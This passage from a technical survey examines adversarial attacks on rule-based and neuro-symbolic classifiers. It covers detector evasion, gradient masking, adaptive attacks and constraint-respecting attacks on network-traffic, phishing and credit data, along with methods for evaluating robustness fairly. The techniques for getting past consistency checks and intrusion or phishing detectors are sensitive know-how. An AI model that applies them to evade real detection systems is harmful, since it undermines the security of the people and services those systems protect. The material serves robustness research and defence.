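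The assumption that the rules stay secret is weak, partly because an attacker may not need to know them. The researchers simulated an attacker who knew neither the network's weights nor its rules by running APGD-CE on a copy of the last-layer network. Even with rules and rejection, accuracy on the ANIMALS photographs was only 56.0%.

Domain knowledge is also usually public, so anyone can guess, for example, that a system will require anything labelled "cat" to be labelled "animal" too. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) took its label hierarchies from WordNet, a free database of English words. It showed that ordinary attacks on multi-label classifiers leave contradictory labels. For example, an attack that removes the label "bicycle" from a photograph may leave "wheeled vehicle" without any specific kind of wheeled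 vehicle, and a consistency check detects this. The paper's own attack first works out the smallest set of other labels that must change too. It removes "wheeled vehicle" along with "bicycle", unless the photograph also contains another wheeled vehicle, such as a car. It then searches for an alteration to the image that changes all of these labels and no others. These attacks succeeded and evaded the check.

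Finally, an attacker can learn rules from data. *An Integer Linear Programming Framework for Mining Constraints from Data* (2020) recovers constraints on a label hierarchy from training examples, and *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (2024) recovers them from a model's own predictions. An attacker who can send a system many images and see all the labels it returns might be able to recover its rules too.

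*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) learned rules about input features from records of network traffic and phishing websites. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples made by PGD broke these rules, so a simple check would have caught those examples. But *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) had already designed attacks that obey rules extracted from the data, and these caused errors in more than 95% of cases. Even when the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features, about half of the attacks succeeded.

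An attacker is less likely to know the threshold, the rule weights or any labels that the system computes but does not show to users. Hiding these details makes an attack harder to tune, but the attacker can compensate by aiming for a very low penalty.

### Detectors without domain knowledge

Many other detectors look for statistical signs that an image is unusual. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten of them and concluded that the properties they relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Many failed even when the attacker did not know about the detector.

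Melacci and colleagues compared their method with a later detector called Neural Rejection. It replaces the network's last layer with a classifier whose scores fall as an image's internal representation moves away from stored training examples, and it rejects an image if no label scores high enough. The fairest comparison uses the same network, trained without rules:

| Test | Rule-based rejection | Neural Rejection |
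|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS, unaltered | 92.7% | 98.6% |
| ANIMALS, transfer, α = 0 | 88.9% | 91.0% |
| ANIMALS, adaptive attack | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100, unaltered | 57.4% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100, transfer, α = 0 | 55.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive attack | 31.1% | 36.5% |

Neural Rejection protected the network about as well as rule-based rejection on ANIMALS and better on CIFAR-100, and it rejected fewer ordinary images. Rule-based rejection did better in most tests only when the network had also been trained with the rules. The researchers did not test Neural Rejection on a rule-trained network, so the advantage may come from the training rather than from rule-based rejection.

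Detectors of either kind can look much stronger than they are when tested against a weak attack. Sotgiu tested a version of Neural Rejection that examines several layers of a CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 95% under standard PGD but 53% under a version of PGD that searches for a good step size, compared with 42% for the undefended network.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a strong detector can be used to build a strong classifier. Suppose a system accepts and correctly labels every unaltered image, and either rejects or correctly labels every image altered by up to ε. To classify an image that an attacker has changed by up to ε/2, one can search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and use that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original image is within range and the system accepts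 it. Any image the search finds is within ε of the original, so its label must be correct.

The search would take far too long in practice, but it can be used to check whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. The argument does not depend on how a detector works, so it also applies to detectors that use rules. If a rule-based system reliably detected every harmful alteration up to 0.5, a slow but equally reliable classifier would exist for alterations up to 0.25.

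## Measuring gains in robustness

High robust accuracy can mean that the model makes few errors within the perturbation budget, or that the attack failed to find the errors that exist. Constraints complicate the measurement further when the inputs are records of real events, because an attacker's altered record must be one that could occur.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

A defence can stop a PGD attack by removing the gradient while leaving the errors in place. Researchers call this gradient masking.

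This can easily happen with the single-layer octagon detector described earlier. A change of 0.01 per pixel can shift its logit by 5, so an attack can cause an error by lowering an octagonal sign's logit from 3 to −2. Multiplying all the detector's weights by 10 raises the sign's logit to 30, and the same pixel changes would lower it to −20. The new detector gives every image the same label as the old one, so it is no more robust.

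However, PGD no longer finds the error. The cross-entropy gradient on the logit is p − 1, and at a logit of 30 the probability p differs from 1 by less than 10⁻¹³. 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to 1, so the gradient is exactly zero and an attack that starts from the original image never moves. Attacking the logit instead of the loss avoids this problem. The logit's gradient is 0.5 or −0.5 for every pixel, and a single step of 0.01 finds the error.

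Training with rules could accidentally cause the same problem, for example when semantic loss pushes the probabilities for unlabelled pictures towards 0 and 1.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The researchers found three causes of masking, each with its own remedy:

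- Some defences contain a step with no usable gradient. The attacker runs the real step to compute the prediction but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Using the approximation for both works much less well.
- Others add randomness, so the gradient from one run is unreliable. The attacker averages it over many runs.
- A defence that repairs an image through many repeated steps acts like a very deep network, and its gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker can search only among images that the repair would leave unchanged, or use a smooth approximation here too.

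One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% by using a smooth approximation of the encoding. Adversarial training alone gave 47% accuracy, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

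A warning sign was already visible in the original results. Attacks transferred from another network had reduced accuracy to 67%, although an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one | Extra steps should help unless the search gets stuck |
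| Transferred or gradient-free attacks succeed more often than those with full access | An attacker with full access could use the same alterations |
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses | The gradient should lead to errors more reliably than chance |
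| A larger budget does not increase the success rate | It permits every alteration that the smaller budget did |

The absence of these signs is only weak evidence that a model does not mask its gradients. In the rescaled octagon detector, two of the five signs are missing, because one-step and iterative attacks fail equally and random noise of 0.01 per pixel typically shifts the logit by only 0.5. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case of masking.

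### Attacks designed for the defence

By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences tested them with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one below what its paper had claimed. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Many of those papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

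A common mistake was an attack objective whose best solution was not a successful attack. Suppose a system rejects any prediction with a rule penalty above 0.3, and an attacker looks for the image with the highest value of

margin − 5 · penalty

where the margin is the lead of the wrong label's logit over the correct one's. Image A has a margin of 10 and a penalty of 0.9, so it scores 5.5. Image B has a margin of 2 and a penalty of 0.2, so it scores 1. A perfect search would return A, which the system rejects, even though B would get past it. Capping the margin at 2 solves the problem, because A then scores −2.5 and B still scores 1. The knowledge-driven attack on rule-based rejection limits its logits in a similar way.

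Tramèr and colleagues also recommend an attack that ignores the output labels. It alters an image until its activations in some hidden layer match those of an ordinary image from another class. This would be a good test of rule-based rejection, since an image whose activations match those of an ostrich photo should also receive a consistent set of labels.

When gradients are unreliable, an attacker can use a search that needs only the model's scores or final decisions. Repeating a search from new starting points and combining several attacks also help. If two attacks each cause errors on 40 of 100 images, and only 10 images are in both groups, robust accuracy is 30%, although testing with either attack alone would give 60%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

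Adding adversarial training to a defence does not make up for a weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the network had trained on examples from an attack that often failed.

### What a smooth loss curve shows

A researcher can also plot the loss at each step of a PGD attack. If the curve rises smoothly and then levels off, the attack may have found the worst permitted image, or the search may be stuck.

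*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports such curves for a small network trained in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The accuracies below come from a 20-step attack with three restarts.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack, budget 0.1 | Attack, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

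The average loss rose and then levelled off for all three networks, including the one with no robustness. The curves of the two adversarially trained networks were almost the same, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, yet their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differed by 60 percentage points. Durgule recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies differed by only 2.3 points, so this contrast is weaker than the paper suggests. The contrast does show that one can learn little about robustness at one budget from a curve recorded at another.

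Even at a single budget, average loss does not determine accuracy. A network can misclassify an image only if it gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 or less, which means a loss of at least 0.69. With an average loss of 0.44, up to 63% of the images could be misclassified, so accuracy could be anywhere from about 37% to 100%.

The direction of the gradient was no better as a guide to robustness. At the start of the attack, successive gradients pointed in similar directions for the network trained at 0.1, with an average cosine similarity of 0.76, compared with only 0.20 for the network trained at 0.2, which was far more robust at the larger budget. The number of steps before the first error separated the networks more clearly, but it also depends on how good the attack is. The study used one small network and one dataset.

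### When constraints bind the attacker

An attacker can change each pixel of a photograph independently, but the values in many other kinds of data depend on each other. A record of network traffic cannot show TCP flags on a connection that used UDP, a different protocol. In a credit application, the debt-to-income ratio has to match the debt and the income. If a system discards impossible records, an alteration δ to a record x is useful to the attacker only if

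‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies every constraint

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) tested how much domain constraints restrict an attacker. They learned the constraints with Valiant's algorithm, which starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes any rule that a real record breaks. If the service SSH appears in the data only with TCP, NTP only with UDP, and DNS with both, the algorithm keeps the rules that SSH requires TCP and NTP requires UDP. It found 5,330 rules for network traffic and 1,995 for phishing websites. The researchers used the form of rule that gives the attacker the most freedom.

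Up to 82% of PGD's examples broke the learned rules. By comparison, only 1.7% of new traffic records and 0.45% of new website records broke rules learned from the training records alone.

The researchers then tried to repair the invalid examples by projection, changing up to a fifth of the features to satisfy the rules. On the phishing data, this restored 34% of model accuracy because many examples no longer fooled the model or could not be repaired. The researchers concluded that constraints make a model more robust.

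Part of this gain comes from counting an example as correctly classified if it still broke a rule after projection. On the phishing data, this applied to about 40% of the PGD examples, enough to account for the whole gain. This scoring is reasonable if the system discards invalid records, but it measures PGD's failure to produce valid ones. Another attack might succeed on the same records.

Sheatsley and colleagues designed such an attack. It changes only the most influential feature at each step, so it disturbs fewer relations between features. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and projection repaired almost all of them.

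### Attacks that respect the constraints

Later attacks include the constraints in the search from the start. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, build on an older method called CPGD, which looks for the record with the highest value of

classification loss − Σ penalty for each broken constraint

CPGD uses a fixed schedule of step sizes and often gets stuck among invalid records. CAPGD, an improved version, halves the step size when progress stalls and starts from both the original record and a random one nearby. After each step, it also recalculates any feature calculated from others, such as a ratio. The full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and, if that fails, uses a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient. The genetic algorithm keeps the altered records that come closest to being valid, close to the original and misclassified.

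In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used CAA to test more than 200 models on five datasets. The table combines the two papers' results for networks without adversarial training. TabTransformer, RLN, STG and TabNet are network designs for tabular data.

| Data and network | Unaltered | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
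| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.0% |
| Credit, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Botnet traffic, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

If CPGD had been the only attack, all five networks would have seemed robust. In the last row, neither gradient attack found a valid error, but CAA made the network misclassify every record, which shows why a gradient-free attack is necessary. Masked gradients could explain why the gradient attacks failed, as could the 360 constraints on the botnet data, which may have trapped the search among invalid records.

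These results change the conclusion drawn from PGD. On the botnet data, TabTransformer kept all its accuracy under CAA, while TabNet lost all of its accuracy. Both were subject to the same constraints, so the constraints alone cannot explain the robustness. On the credit data, CAA reduced the accuracy of four of the five network designs to between 0% and 7.9%. Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3% and RLN's from 0% to 63.0%.

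Every network kept at least 92% accuracy on the malware data, with or without adversarial training. Each malware record has 24,222 features, and each of the seven constraints involves most of them. The networks may be robust on this data, but a search over so many linked features could also have missed errors.

Simonetto and colleagues found that, for networks with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignore the domain constraints did not predict robustness to attacks that obey them. An engineer who compared networks using only the simpler, unconstrained attacks could therefore choose one that is less robust to constrained attacks.

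*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) presents a different gradient-based attack, CAP, which gives each constraint its own weight and increases that weight while the altered record breaks the constraint. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a valid, misclassified record within an L2 budget of 0.4. MoEvA2 is a version of the genetic algorithm in CAA.

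| Data | PGD | MoEvA2 | CAP | MoEvA2, larger search | CAP, more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.0% | 19.4% | 45.2% | 69.4% | 56.6% |
| Network intrusion | 2.2% | 63.4% | 83.8% | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| Medical devices | 12.6% | 95.2% | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Water treatment | 32.8% | 89.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Water distribution | 1.0% | 3.8% | 25.6% | 28.0% | 28.8% |

Testing with PGD alone would again have suggested that the constraints protect these models. The ranking of the other two attacks, CAP and MoEvA2, depends on how much computation they are allowed. Each attack ran for 300 steps in the first comparison and 625 in the second, where MoEvA2 also tested ten times as many candidates at once. With these settings, MoEvA2 overtook CAP on the credit data, although each of its steps took about six times as long.

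Results on the two water datasets are weak evidence about real plants, because the only constraint was one linear relation that the researchers had learned from normal readings. In a real plant, sensor readings must also be consistent with the physics of the pumps and tanks.

### Separating the rules from everything else

A method that uses rules often has other advantages over an ordinary network, such as extra labels, more networks or more training. In a fair comparison, the ordinary network has the same data, including any unlabelled examples, a similar size and a similar amount of computation. If a rule-based method uses 600 gradient computations per image to search for violations, the ordinary network should get as many for standard adversarial training.

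Further controls separate the rules from the information that comes with them. Suppose a researcher tests five versions of a road-sign system, with these invented results:

| Version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40% |
| Larger ordinary network with the same computing budget | 44% |
| Network with extra labels for shape and lettering, no rules | 52% |
| Extra labels and false rules | 51% |
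| Extra labels and true rules | 55% |

The true rules add only 3 of the 15 percentage points gained between the first and last rows. Most of the gain comes from the extra computation and labels, so comparing only those two rows would overstate the effect of the rules. CARE's results on malicious PDF files are similar, since a network with the same extra labels but no rules did almost as well.

The false rules test whether the content of the rules matters, so they should match the true ones in number, form and weight. One way to do this is to assign each sign another sign's shape. If false rules help as much as true ones, the benefit probably comes from having an additional penalty, which can discourage overconfident predictions even when the rules are false. If false rules do harm, the gap between the last two rows overstates the benefit of the true rules, and the version without rules is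 the better baseline.

Even the 3 points might be chance. Suppose accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

3 · √(2/5) ≈ 1.9 points

The difference is then only about 1.6 standard errors. It would take eight runs of each version to bring it to two.

Attacks also need enough computation for a fair test. Athalye and colleagues argue that limiting the attacker's computing time is not meaningful, because making an attack ten times slower does not make a defence more robust. A practical test is to increase the attack's steps and restarts until the network's accuracy stops falling.

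### Consistent answers that are still wrong

Rule satisfaction needs to be measured separately from robust accuracy because it can rise without any gain in robust accuracy. Suppose an attacker alters 100 round speed-limit signs and tests two networks on them, one trained only on data and the other also trained with the rule "if stop, then octagon".

| Output or measure | Data only | With the rule |
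|---|---|---|
| "Speed limit" and "not octagonal" | 40 | 40 |
| "Stop" and "not octagonal" | 30 | 0 |
| "Stop" and "octagonal" | 30 | 60 |
| Rule satisfaction | 70% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Shape correct | 70% | 40% |

The second network resolved every contradiction by also predicting the wrong shape. It now satisfies the rule on every sign, but it doesn't label any more signs correctly. A reasoning shortcut has a similar effect, because the concepts satisfy the rules without having their intended meaning.

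The difference matters if the system also withholds any prediction that breaks the rule. It would then withhold 30 predictions and mislabel 30 signs with the first network, but withhold none and mislabel 60 with the second. Training with the rule would therefore double the number of mislabeled signs.

Melacci and colleagues scored refusals of attacked images as successes, which would give these two systems accuracies of 70% and 40%. A study should therefore report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, for both unaltered and attacked inputs. It can then give separate figures for clean accuracy, robust accuracy and rule satisfaction.

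### The checklist applied to published methods

The table applies these standards to the main methods described so far. Some are meant to correct wrong labels or guarantee consistent outputs, so their designers had no reason to test them against attacks.

| Method | Attack or damage tested | Most useful control | Most useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative Linear Logic | PGD and a formal verifier | Other logics with the same rules | Larger networks |
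| Retraining on rule violations (Dankworth and colleagues) | PGD, probably on images made for the original networks | Retraining on a reversed attack | New attacks on the retrained networks |
| Logic-LNCL | Real annotators' mistakes | The same method without rules and with worse rules | Mistakes that most annotators share |
| Domain-adapted networks | Noise designed to break the rules | The same network without the penalty | Errors that break no rule |
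| Semantic probabilistic layers | Ordinary test data | Semantic loss | Any adaptive attack |
| Neural probabilistic circuits | PGD on chosen attributes | The original circuit | An attack on the final class |
| Scallop | PGD with full access | Trained layers in place of the program | A gradient-free attack |
| DeepProbLog | Tampered training data | An ordinary network with the same encoder | Other neuro-symbolic systems |
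| KEMLP | PGD on the main classifier, and attacks on an imitation | The same classifier without detectors | A joint attack on the classifier and detectors |
| CARE | A proof for small L2 changes | The same detectors with a linear classifier | Equal computing budgets |
| Rule-based rejection (Melacci and colleagues) | An adaptive attack that knows the rules | Incomplete and false rules | The same attack with repeated restarts |

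Several of these checks need no new training. In KEMLP, for example, a single PGD search could target the classifier and all the detectors at once by using a smooth approximation of GrabCut's gradient.
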